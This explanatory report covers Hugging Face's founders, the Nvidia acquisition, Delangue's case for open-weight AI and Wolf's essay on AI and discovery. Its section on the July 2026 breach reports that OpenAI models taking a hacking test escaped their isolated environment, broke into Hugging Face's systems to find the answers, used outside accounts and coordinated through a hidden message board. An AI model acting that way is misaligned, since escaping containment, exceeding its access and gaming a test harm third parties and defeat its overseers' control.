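# Hugging Face's leaders and public voices: Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond, Thomas Wolf and key staff

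## Who founded Hugging Face, and who runs it now?

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the Hub, the largest public website for storing and sharing AI models, datasets and small applications. Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded it in New York in 2016 and still lead it. In September 2026 they agreed to sell it for $12.93 billion to the chipmaker Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang. As of mid-November the sale had not closed.

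Much of the argument around the company is about who may hold a copy of an AI model. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have downloaded copies, nobody can take them back. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through a service that the developer can restrict or withdraw. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples of closed models, and the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia buys Hugging Face for $13 billion despite OpenAI hacking* draws the same contrast between open and closed. Strictly, open-source AI also requires the developer to release the code and information about the training, but people often say "open source" when they mean the weights alone.

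### Three founders and a chatbot

Delangue came to AI from the business side. As a teenager he and his brother sold imported motorbikes on eBay, and as a student in Dublin in 2011 he started UniShared, a platform for sharing the content of university lectures with people who weren't there. He then turned down a job at Google to join Moodstocks, a Paris startup whose app recognised objects through a phone's camera, and later worked in product and marketing at other startups. These details come from Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a favourable profile published in 2023 by Sequoia, a venture firm that invests in Hugging Face.

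Chaumond was an engineer in France's economics ministry. Wolf had trained as a physicist, worked in research and then moved into patent law. Chaumond had known Delangue for years, and he knew Wolf from engineering school and from a band they both played in, according to Osman, Sewell and Balasinorwala in *Hugging Face*, a company analysis updated in January 2026. In New York, Delangue and Chaumond signed up for an online engineering course from Stanford and gathered a study group of about three dozen people, including Wolf. By the end of the course, the three had agreed to start a company.

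The founders' first product was a chatbot for teenagers, an "AI best friend", and they named the company after the hugging-face emoji to suit it. Delangue found Siri and Alexa "extremely boring" because they only did chores. A bot that could chat about anything was hard to build in 2016. It needed several models working together to pick out information, judge the user's mood and compose a reply, and the founders had to gather, label and store data for each one. Users eventually exchanged more than a billion messages with the bot, according to Eifling, but the tools the team built while developing it proved more valuable.

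Hugging Face's turning point came in October 2018, when Google released a language model called BERT. BERT was a transformer, a design that considers how all the words in a sentence relate to one another and can learn from unlabelled text. Google's version ran only on TensorFlow, Google's own programming framework. Within a week Hugging Face had a working version for PyTorch, a rival framework, and gave the code away on GitHub. Wolf worked on the conversion, although Eifling credits the whole team, as do Osman and colleagues. Chaumond has said that the episode made the company's direction clear. In 2019 the founders formally gave up the consumer business for open-source tools, and the chatbot ended.

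Transformers and the Hub replaced it. Transformers is a free code library that developers can use to load and run a published model in a few lines. The Hub is the site that hosts the models. It held about 200,000 public models in 2023 and 2.4 million in January 2026. By September, more than 18 million people were using it to share over 3 million models, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

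### Who does what

Delangue is chief executive, Chaumond is chief technology officer and Wolf is chief science officer, according to Osman and colleagues. Wolf's title is "chief scientist" in a photograph caption in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026), presumably for the same post.

Delangue, the chief executive, is the main spokesman and has made the role informal. In 2023 Hugging Face had no community manager, and Delangue answered users' technical complaints on Twitter himself. When he announced a casual meeting of users in San Francisco that March, about 5,000 people came. He also gave all of the company's employees, then 160, access to its official social media accounts. This is unusual, and it means a post in the company's name may not have gone through him.

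Chaumond is much less visible. He is responsible for the company's technology, including the libraries and the Hub that everything else there depends on. Part of that engineering work improved security. PyTorch traditionally saved model weights in a format called pickle, which can carry hidden code, so someone who opened a stranger's file might unknowingly run a malicious program. Hugging Face created a replacement, safetensors, which stores only the raw numbers, so loading a file cannot run anything else. Safetensors does not limit what a model can do for the person who downloads it, and Chaumond's views on that subject are hard to find. Eifling reports Delangue's opinion of the fears about very advanced AI but not Chaumond's, and Forlini quotes the other two founders on the sale without naming him. Wolf also speaks in public, mainly about research.

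### How the company earns money

Most of what Hugging Face offers is free, and about 97% of its users pay nothing. Individuals can pay $9 a month for more storage and extra features, and teams pay from $20 per user per month for shared workspaces. Customers who run models on the company's servers pay for computing time, from $0.033 an hour for the most basic machine. Large firms buy contracts with private hosting, access controls and audit logs, and more than 2,000 of them were paying customers by June 2025, according to Osman and colleagues. The free services attract developers, whose models make the Hub worth visiting, and some of their employers become paying customers.

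Hugging Face's revenue is less certain than press figures suggest. In June 2026 Delangue put it at an annual run-rate of $100 million, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview posted in July, also puts annual recurring revenue above $100 million. But in September *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) valued the company at about 86 times revenue, based on revenue of $150 million.

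| Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $10 million | Osman and colleagues |
| 2022 | about $15 million | estimate in Osman and colleagues |
| 2023 | about $70 million, annualised | Osman and colleagues |
| 2024 | about $130 million | estimate in Osman and colleagues |
| June 2026 | $100 million, annualised | Delangue |
| September 2026 | $150 million, annualised | Stanciuc |

The two figures for 2026 can both be right. Revenue may have grown by half over the summer, which is fast but possible. Betaworks, an early investor, reported that open-weight models' share of the text that AI systems process in commercial use had jumped from 28% to 62% in two months. Or the September figure may include usage fees that "recurring" revenue excludes. The 2024 estimate of $130 million is probably wrong, because the chief executive would hardly have been marking the passage of $100 million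 in mid-2026 if the company had taken more than that two years earlier, and his figure is the better evidence. On his figure, Nvidia agreed to pay nearly 130 times revenue. Whichever figure is used, Nvidia was paying far more for the Hub's position among developers than for the company's present income.

### The sale to Nvidia

Delangue had turned buyers away for years. In 2022 he talked of listing the company on the stock exchange with an emoji as its ticker symbol. Nvidia already held a small stake from the 2023 funding round, which valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion, and late in 2025 it reportedly offered to invest another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for $12.9bn* takes that account from the Financial Times. The founders reportedly declined because the investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder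 and they wanted the platform to stay independent. Forlini reports that Delangue would not confirm the offer to reporters and told them that coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality".

Less than a year later Delangue sold the whole company to Nvidia. Huang said that Delangue approached him: "Clem came to me as he considered the next chapter of Hugging Face". Salesforce had reportedly tried to buy the company first, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Huang also said that he would have liked Hugging Face to stay independent but that there were rival bidders, a remark in the headline of *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. These statements are reasonably consistent, since a founder who expects his company to be bought has reason to choose the buyer.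 Delangue said that "the planets aligned" over the summer, and that Nvidia's support gave the company a better chance of reaching 100 million users. In July both companies had backed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early. The same summer OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's repositories, which made the company known well outside its industry.

About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia stock goes to employees who stay on, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which all invested in 2023. The three founders and their staff are to join Nvidia and keep running the platform.

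Nvidia made three promises of neutrality in its 8-K, the report that a listed American company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. It promised that Hugging Face will remain an open platform, that people can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and that the platform will keep supporting other makers' chips. A fourth promise, that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it, is not in the filing. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' public commitments, traces it to Huang's personal account on X. It also appears in Huang's announcement on Nvidia's corporate blog, so the company did publish it, though less formally than the other three. None of the four promises is a contract with the people who use the Hub.

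Nvidia could also keep every one of these promises and still make the platform favour its own chips. Eric Hartford, who makes an open-weight model called Dolphin, told Forlini that the Transformers library is "the gatekeeper for model releases", because developers expect a new model to work with it. Hartford thinks the library has favoured Nvidia so far only because most people use Nvidia's chips, and that ownership will add a motive for doing so. Nvidia could subsidise computing time on its chips, or make sure the instructions for them come out first and are the most complete. Developers with AMD chips could still use the platform, but it would work less well for them. Such favouritism might show up in Optimum, a Hugging Face library that speeds up models on particular hardware and has separate packages for chips from Nvidia, Intel and Amazon. If the packages for Nvidia's rivals fall behind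 after the sale, the promise of support will have lost much of its value.

The trade publication The Register went further and called on regulators to block the deal. It compared Nvidia to a carmaker buying both the main fuel distributor and the schools that train mechanics. Delangue has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, which makes his choice of buyer awkward.

### Huang's departure

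On 11 November 2026 Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation as chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive. Inside the Suits points out that neither the filing announcing the change nor the accompanying press release mentions Hugging Face. The three promises in the September filing remain the company's own. The fourth always depended more on Huang's word, and he no longer holds a post at Nvidia.

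Delangue wrote on X within a day that it was a very sad day and that Hugging Face would fight harder than before for open-source AI, because the cause was too important to slow down now, according to Le Monde Informatique. Kress offered reassurance on 17 November, on Nvidia's first call with financial analysts after the resignation. IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026), a Chinese account based on a TechCrunch report, says she committed Nvidia to a lively ecosystem of open models and said the two companies would expand the platform together and make AI more open, more capable and easier to obtain. Her wording nearly matches Huang's September announcement, which suggests that the plan had not changed. However, the remarks IT168 reports do not mention rival chips, and analysts did not ask directly about the acquisition afterwards.

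Regulators must also approve the deal, and the US Justice Department is examining it. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same date. Until then, Hugging Face remains a separate company run by Delangue.

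## What does Clément Delangue argue about openness and AI risk?

Delangue thinks the biggest risk in AI is concentration of power, because a few companies or states could end up with most of the capability and wealth and make most of the decisions. To prevent this, he wants models released openly, which he thinks also makes AI safer. He made this case to the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023. Three years later, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he said the incident "proves a point we've long believed".

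### From concentration to safety

In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) told the committee that "a few high-resource organizations" dominated AI and gave outsiders little or no access to their new systems, including those based on open research. He asked for policies that would help many people add to the "breadth" of AI's uses, not just help a select few build more capable models.

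Open models are supposed to change that balance, because a university or a small firm can use one without the developer's permission. Delangue applied the idea to security in a television interview on 2 August 2026, printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), saying that open models "remove the asymmetry of power and capabilities" between attackers and defenders.

Access also lets outsiders find faults and work on remedies. In 2023 Delangue gave the example of watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that software can recognise it as machine-written. Researchers at the University of Maryland did well-known work on this with OPT, a language model released by Meta. He also cited a Stanford study of how far AI developers complied with the European Union's AI Act. Hugging Face's BigScience project was the only provider to score above 75%, while many others, including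 Anthropic, scored below 25%. He concluded that openness "cultivates safe innovation". He put it more sharply in a July 2026 statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026): "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

The early steps of Delangue's argument are stronger than its conclusion. Open release does reduce a few firms' control over the technology, and the watermarking work is a fair example of safety research that needed access to a model. The Stanford scores are weaker evidence because they largely measured disclosure, and a well-documented model can still be dangerous. The meaning of "open" also changes during the argument. Outsiders need the training data to audit what a model learned from. Delangue asked for that data in 2023, but many developers of open-weight models don't release it. With the weights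 alone, outsiders can test and modify a model. If they find a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot correct the copies people already have.

Delangue conceded some of this at the time, telling the committee that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors" and that every system needs measures against misuse. He said Hugging Face uses documentation, limits on who can download sensitive models, moderation, and licences that forbid certain uses. His spoken testimony was more patriotic than the written version, with VentureBeat quoting him as calling open science and open-source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests".

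On CBS three years later, he proposed no limits on open models. The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, asked whether he wanted a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. He did not say yes or no, but answered that the trouble had come from unreleased models, so preventing releases was no solution. That is a good objection to the government's 30-day review of models before release, which Brennan had raised earlier, but a poor one to the bill as she described it, because a shutdown order could also apply to an unreleased model.

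Delangue wanted more disclosure. He called for a legal duty to report cyberattacks by AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. He also wanted outsiders to see the agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. He also pointed to the July open letter supporting open models.

### The July 2026 breach

The breach is Delangue's favourite example, but it is also the hardest case for his argument. It fits his view of secrecy because OpenAI, a closed company, lost control of models it was testing in private. But OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test, and anyone with the skill to retrain an open-weight model can do the same to it. The breach therefore also showed what strangers could do with open weights of equal ability.

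The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking skill when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

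The damage to Hugging Face was limited. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, advised users to change their access tokens and reported the matter to law enforcement. The consequences were larger at OpenAI, which shut down the unreleased prototype that had taken part and announced stricter controls that would slow its research (OpenAI, 2026). It had also found that the models used four accounts on four other services. By early August OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of chip time on the investigation, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

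Delangue was mild towards OpenAI at first. "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent", he said on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On CBS he attributed the failure to engineering, saying that "engineers can make mistakes sometimes". He compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people trust to run by itself but which can still leak. He was firmer about supervision, telling Forlini that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Reuters reported that OpenAI staff saw the signs only on the weekend after Hugging Face's disclosure, which would make his criticism fair, though OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity.

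On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI's executives, he also published two requests to the company on X. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) describes both. The first, "radical transparency", meant releasing the agents' traces for researchers to study. The second was for $100 million worth of computing power, equal to about a year of Hugging Face's revenue, for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences. He did not sue or ask for cash. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared.

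OpenAI provided some transparency. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders can learn a good deal from reports like these, but researchers need the traces Delangue had asked for to test the interpretation.

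The analysis, which described how the agents had worked together through a hidden message board, set off a dispute about describing agents in human terms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about them as several AI "civilizations". Delangue objected to accounts that humanise agents, which is consistent with his dishwasher comparison. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that it is "extremely hard" to describe the incident without such language.

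Delangue and Khlaaf are right that OpenAI is answerable for its systems, whatever words people use. But the dishwasher comparison leaves out what was new, because a leaking dishwasher has failed at its task, whereas these agents tried thousands of routes, most of which failed, until some worked. The economist Christian Catalini's explanation, also in Axios, fits better. He said the agents were solving the kind of problem developers had repeatedly trained them to solve, which keeps the responsibility with the developer and still accounts for behaviour nobody had planned.

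### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. They first used Anthropic's Opus and Fable, closed frontier models (among the most capable at the time). The work required submitting real attack commands, and the models' guardrails (training or filters that make a model refuse requests judged dangerous) blocked much of it because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

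Delangue told CBS that his staff had used "the American version of a Chinese model", one that Nvidia had modified, but only Z.ai's original appears in the disclosure. Either way, Hugging Face controlled the copy it ran, so the logs were not exposed to Z.ai. Running a model locally does not by itself rule out flaws that its developer trained into it.

The episode does show that a defender who relies entirely on hosted models can lose access to them during an emergency. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls it the strongest case yet that uneven access to models is hurting software security. Hugging Face concluded that security teams should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

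The incident does not prove that open models are, as Delangue said on CBS, the "only way" for defenders to protect themselves. Within days, OpenAI offered another way when it admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders its models with fewer restrictions. In such programmes, the developer decides who gets in, and the defender may still have to send sensitive data to outside machines. But they could have solved the immediate problem without giving attackers the same tool. GLM-5.2 also did not stop the attack alone. According to the disclosure, an automated alert system spotted the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 analysed the log. Hugging Face added that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but Delangue left this out on television.

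### Objections and replies

After the breach, OpenAI deactivated its prototype, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. Z.ai could never do that to GLM-5.2, because nobody can recall released weights. Delangue can correctly answer that the prototype did its damage without being released, but this shows only that closed models need better containment. His 2023 testimony contains a better reply, which is to test models for risks and limit access to the sensitive ones. Developers would have to do this before releasing the weights, and it means accepting that some models should not be fully open.

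Releasing a model's weights openly also makes them available to attackers. Delangue replies that determined attackers already ignore the rules, so restrictions mostly hamper defenders who obey them. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it did not yet know whether the intruder was a closed model with its guardrails bypassed or "an unrestricted open-weight one". Delangue's reply is strong for cybersecurity, because a model that can find a flaw can often help to fix it. But even with the same tools, defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to find and close every route in, while an attacker needs only one. Small organisations may also lack the machines to run a model like GLM-5.2. The reply is weaker still for harms that cannot be fixed with software.

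One such harm is sexual images made without the subject's consent. On 30 July 2026, Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Delangue about tools on the Hub that people had used to make these images, citing a WIRED investigation published two days earlier. The committee asked how Hugging Face divides responsibility for preventing misuse between itself, the model's developer and the person running the tool, and how victims can report a tool. Hugging Face can take down a tool it hosts but not downloaded copies of the model behind it, and giving victims the same model would not protect them.

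Delangue also has a business interest in this argument, since a law restricting open weights would directly hurt Hugging Face. In an interview with Turing Post, he discussed the reverse problem, that companies can use safety as cover for their business interests. Both charges are plausible, but neither settles whether open release is safe. His interest is a reason to check his evidence, and the qualification missing from his CBS remarks is the kind of omission one would expect from someone with that interest. In his favour, a legal duty to disclose attacks by agents would also bind his own company.

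His agreement to sell to Nvidia is harder to reconcile with his views, because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. The best defence is that Nvidia wants many model developers to succeed. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, explains that if a few large customers controlled AI, they would design their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep the Hub open, and the sale could reduce concentration among model developers. But it would increase concentration elsewhere, because the main seller of AI chips would own the main place where people share models. Lambert also expects Nvidia's generous funding of open models to end now that Huang has resigned. If one executive's departure can do that, open AI in America already depended heavily on Nvidia, and making Hugging Face part of the company does conflict with Delangue's views.

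### His forecasts

Delangue's forecasts often follow from his argument, so they partly test it. In December 2024 he predicted that China would start to lead the AI race in 2025 because it led in open-source AI. He was half right, since Chinese developers moved ahead in open-weight models but American companies still had the most capable models overall. He also predicted at the time that Hugging Face would reach 15 million "AI builders". That was about right, though perhaps a little early, since the Hub had passed that number of users by September 2026.

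In November 2025 he said that there was an "LLM bubble" and that it might burst in 2026. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He thought too much money rested on the idea of one huge model for every purpose, when smaller, specialised ones would often do, but he did not think AI as a whole was overvalued. He was still discussing the bubble in May 2026, in the interview *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble* (2026). The best evidence for his view is that AI shares fell sharply that autumn. But investors were worrying about returns on AI spending in general, and in September Nvidia had agreed to pay a very high price for his company. The large general models also kept improving.

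Delangue made his boldest forecast in August 2026, when he said China might lead at the frontier by the end of the year or in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face and that Delangue blamed American laboratories for working in silos. Downloads are poor evidence about the frontier, though, because the best American models are closed and so aren't counted. In mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, all of them American and closed. A Chinese lead by the end of 2026 now looks very unlikely, though one in 2027 is still possible.

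## Does Thomas Wolf's argument about AI and scientific discovery hold up?

Thomas Wolf's argument holds up in part. Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, wrote in March 2025 that current methods would produce obedient assistants, not scientific revolutionaries. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with his view that they mostly fill gaps in what people already know. But people chose those problems, and Wolf thinks choosing the question is the hard part.

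### His work in open research

Wolf mostly builds things for other researchers to use. His 2026 speaker biography for the RAISE Summit, an AI conference, lists the Transformers library and BigScience, a collaboration in which more than 1,000 researchers built a large language model in the open. They released the model, BLOOM, in 2022. It had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and was trained on text in 46 human languages. The biography also mentions FineWeb, a huge collection of filtered web text for training models.

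Wolf wants developers to share their methods as well as their models, which is a stricter standard than open weights. As a physicist, he had struggled to obtain Soviet research on superconductors, according to Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *Building the “App Store” for Robots*. He concluded that teaching people to train a model is worth more than giving them its weights.

Since early 2024, Wolf has also built up the company's robotics work. LeRobot, its free robotics library, gives programmers datasets, training methods and hardware controls. To go with it, Hugging Face designed a robotic arm meant to cost about $100, bought the manufacturer Pollen Robotics, and in July 2025 began taking orders for Reachy Mini, a $300 robot. The main obstacle is data. A robot that has learned a task in a room with red walls may fail in one with green walls, so Wolf wants many people to record demonstrations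 in different places and share them. He is doubtful about humanoid robots. In a July talk, *Laura Modiano (OpenAI) & Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face) Fireside* (2026), he said that their roughly 60 actuators, the parts that move the joints, would keep the price above $5,000.

Wolf's clearest argument against depending on closed models also comes from robotics. If a robot's model runs on a distant server and the connection drops, the robot could run into a wall or a child, so he wants the model as close to the hardware as possible. This is a good reason to run models locally, but a manufacturer could also install a closed model in its robots. Openness matters more when the owner wants to inspect or change the model.

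In *AI of the Hurricane*, an onstage conversation in November 2025, he added that models reflect the values and languages of the people who train them. A model trained mostly on English may therefore work poorly for Polish users. He also warned that developers gain little from releasing one open model and then stopping. His example was Z.ai, the developer of GLM, which kept its models closed for about two years and lost its following.

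### From good students to yes-men

Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, begins with his own schooling. He always had top marks and could predict the exam questions. Then he started a PhD and found that he was a mediocre researcher, who could invent little that was not already in a book. He generalises from this as follows:

1. Good students answer questions that other people have set.
2. Scientific breakthroughs come from asking new questions, often against what everyone believes.
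3. Developers train models to be helpful, and test them on hard questions with known answers, so they are producing good students.
4. Unless developers change what they reward, they will get "a country of yes-men on servers".

Wolf's model of a breakthrough is Copernicus's proposal that the Earth orbits the sun, which went against all the knowledge of the time. His examples of the wrong kind of test are Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two sets of very difficult questions with definite answers.

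Wolf describes what models were doing in 2025 as "manifold filling". In machine learning, a manifold is a smooth surface on which data are assumed to lie. If human knowledge is a set of points on such a surface, a model can fill in the gaps between the points but does not extend the surface. The metaphor is suggestive but loose. Every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so in a sense all of mathematics is gap-filling, yet mathematicians still count a new theorem as new knowledge.

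Wolf also answers an obvious counterexample, AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One move that helped it win, the 37th of the second game, looked like a mistake to experts at first. Wolf calls the move a straight-A answer to a question posed by the rules of Go. He says an Einstein-level achievement would be to invent Go itself or, in mathematics, to open up a new field by connecting unrelated ones.

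Newcomer's *Novelty and Discovery* (2025) reports that Wolf made the same objection to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a harder case for him than Go because he had written that paradigm shifts usually earn Nobel prizes, and AlphaFold's creators won one for answering a question biologists had posed decades earlier. Answering an existing question can evidently matter as much to science as the discoveries he had in mind.

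In June 2025 Wolf put the point more strongly, saying, "In science, asking the question is the hard part" (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*). That October he stressed a technical reason. Language models learn to predict the most likely next word, while a scientist looks for something "surprisingly unlikely" that turns out to be true (Newsio, 2025). By breakthroughs he meant ideas worthy of a Nobel prize, according to OODA Loop's *Why current AI models won’t make scientific breakthroughs*.

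The point about likely words is the weakest part of his case. Every step of a proof can be natural even when the result surprises everyone, so a series of likely words can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct one, however improbable it was at first. But somebody still has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, so reinforcement learning rewards good students too, and Wolf's main argument still holds.

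More seriously, Wolf does not explain how to tell a scientist like Copernicus from a crank. Most challenges to accepted science are wrong, and a model that asked "What if everyone is wrong about this?" about everything would mostly waste people's time. *Artificial Iconoclasts*, Siegler's reply to Wolf, suggests that AI might need a foil. Developers can easily instruct one model to attack another's conclusions, but knowing which objections deserve an experiment is difficult.

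### The test he proposes

Wolf wants tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints, and ask questions that open new lines of research. One way is to take a recent discovery the model cannot know about, a modern equivalent of special relativity, and see whether the model starts asking the right questions. He admits this is difficult because developers train models on nearly everything people have written.

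Even if the training data contained no trace of the discovery, the results would be hard to interpret. The examiners know what was discovered, so they may read a vague question as a prediction of it and give no credit to a good question that leads elsewhere. Most human scientists would also fail the test. A fair version would cover many discoveries, give the same material to experts from a neighbouring field, and use judges who do not know which questions came from a model.

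Wolf did not pursue the idea when he spoke about benchmarks at a London conference in May 2025. He said the older academic tests were "mostly all saturated", meaning that the top models all score about equally well. He recommended testing how well models carry out tasks and suit a particular use, according to Nolan (2025), in *It's getting harder to tell which company is winning the AI race*. None of these tests measures whether a model asks good questions, and neither does Your Bench, a tool Hugging Face had already made that builds a test from a user's own documents.

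### What Amodei predicted

Wolf was replying to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who published a long, optimistic essay in October 2024. Wolf paraphrased Amodei as predicting that a "country of Einsteins" would exist within a year or two, and that all the scientific discoveries of the 21st century would then happen in 5 to 10 years.

*Machines of Loving Grace* makes a narrower claim than Wolf's version of it. Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years' progress in 5 to 10 years for biology and medicine. He extended the forecast to neuroscience but was less confident about economic growth. The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which he described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He also saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI would favour peace or democracy, whereas Wolf told Nolan that the essay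 has AI bringing peace to the world.

Wolf and Amodei agree on more than Wolf's tone suggests. Both think a handful of discoveries, perhaps one or two a year, account for much of scientific progress. Amodei thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many are independent, so researchers could work on them in parallel. But he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because even powerful AI would have to wait for cells to grow and for animal experiments that can take months.

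Wolf does not really contest any of that. He argues that current training will not produce the geniuses, whereas Amodei mostly assumes they will exist and asks what would follow. Even if powerful AI had arrived this year, the forecast would have until at least 2031 to come true, so events in 2026 cannot confirm or refute it.

Wolf and Amodei both use CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, as an example, and both get its history partly wrong. Wolf writes that biologists had generally considered CRISPR a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes 25 years after its discovery. Japanese researchers did find the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, and Doudna and Charpentier published their proposal in 2012, but nobody in the 1980s knew what the sequences did. In 2005 three groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched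 viral DNA, which suggested a role in immunity, and experiments confirmed it in 2007. The step from a known immune system to an editing tool therefore took about five years. Amodei gives the same dates, so Wolf may have taken them from him.

The correction weakens Wolf's argument. Biologists saw the use for CRISPR soon after they understood it, whereas in Wolf's version they knew a fact for 25 years before anyone dared to see it differently. The clue that helped them understand it came from comparing sequences with known ones, and Amodei expects AI to be good at connecting scattered facts in this way. The correction also weakens Amodei's case somewhat, because it leaves less time in which a cleverer biologist could have thought of gene editing.

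### The results of 2026

In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level math questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Much bigger results followed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, Fortune (2026) reports. Erdős thought that the number of pairs of points on a plane lying exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

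In July Anthropic's Fable model produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Roughly, the conjecture was that if a transformation built from polynomials doesn't flatten space at any point, another such transformation can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

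In September OpenAI announced a result on the equations of fluid flow. According to Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result and accused the company of misconduct the day before. The dispute makes OpenAI's result a poor case for judging what a model achieved by itself.

The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from OpenAI, is a better one. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast method can do it. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

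Wolf may have been right in March 2025 when he wrote that language models had not generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but that is no longer a fair description. His remark to Nolan that once someone has asked a question "often the answer is quite obvious" is wrong for mathematics, where the Jacobian question had been open for 87 years. The label "yes-men" also fits badly, since a model has contradicted Erdős.

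Wolf partly foresaw this. He was "quite convinced" that a model would soon find at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' own, and he said in advance that this would not count as a paradigm shift, so he did not raise his standard afterwards. But his standard varies within the essay. He counts CRISPR as a paradigm shift because someone found a new use for a known thing, and a completely new construction in a proof might be a comparable achievement. If the standard is instead inventing Go, hardly any human scientist meets it.

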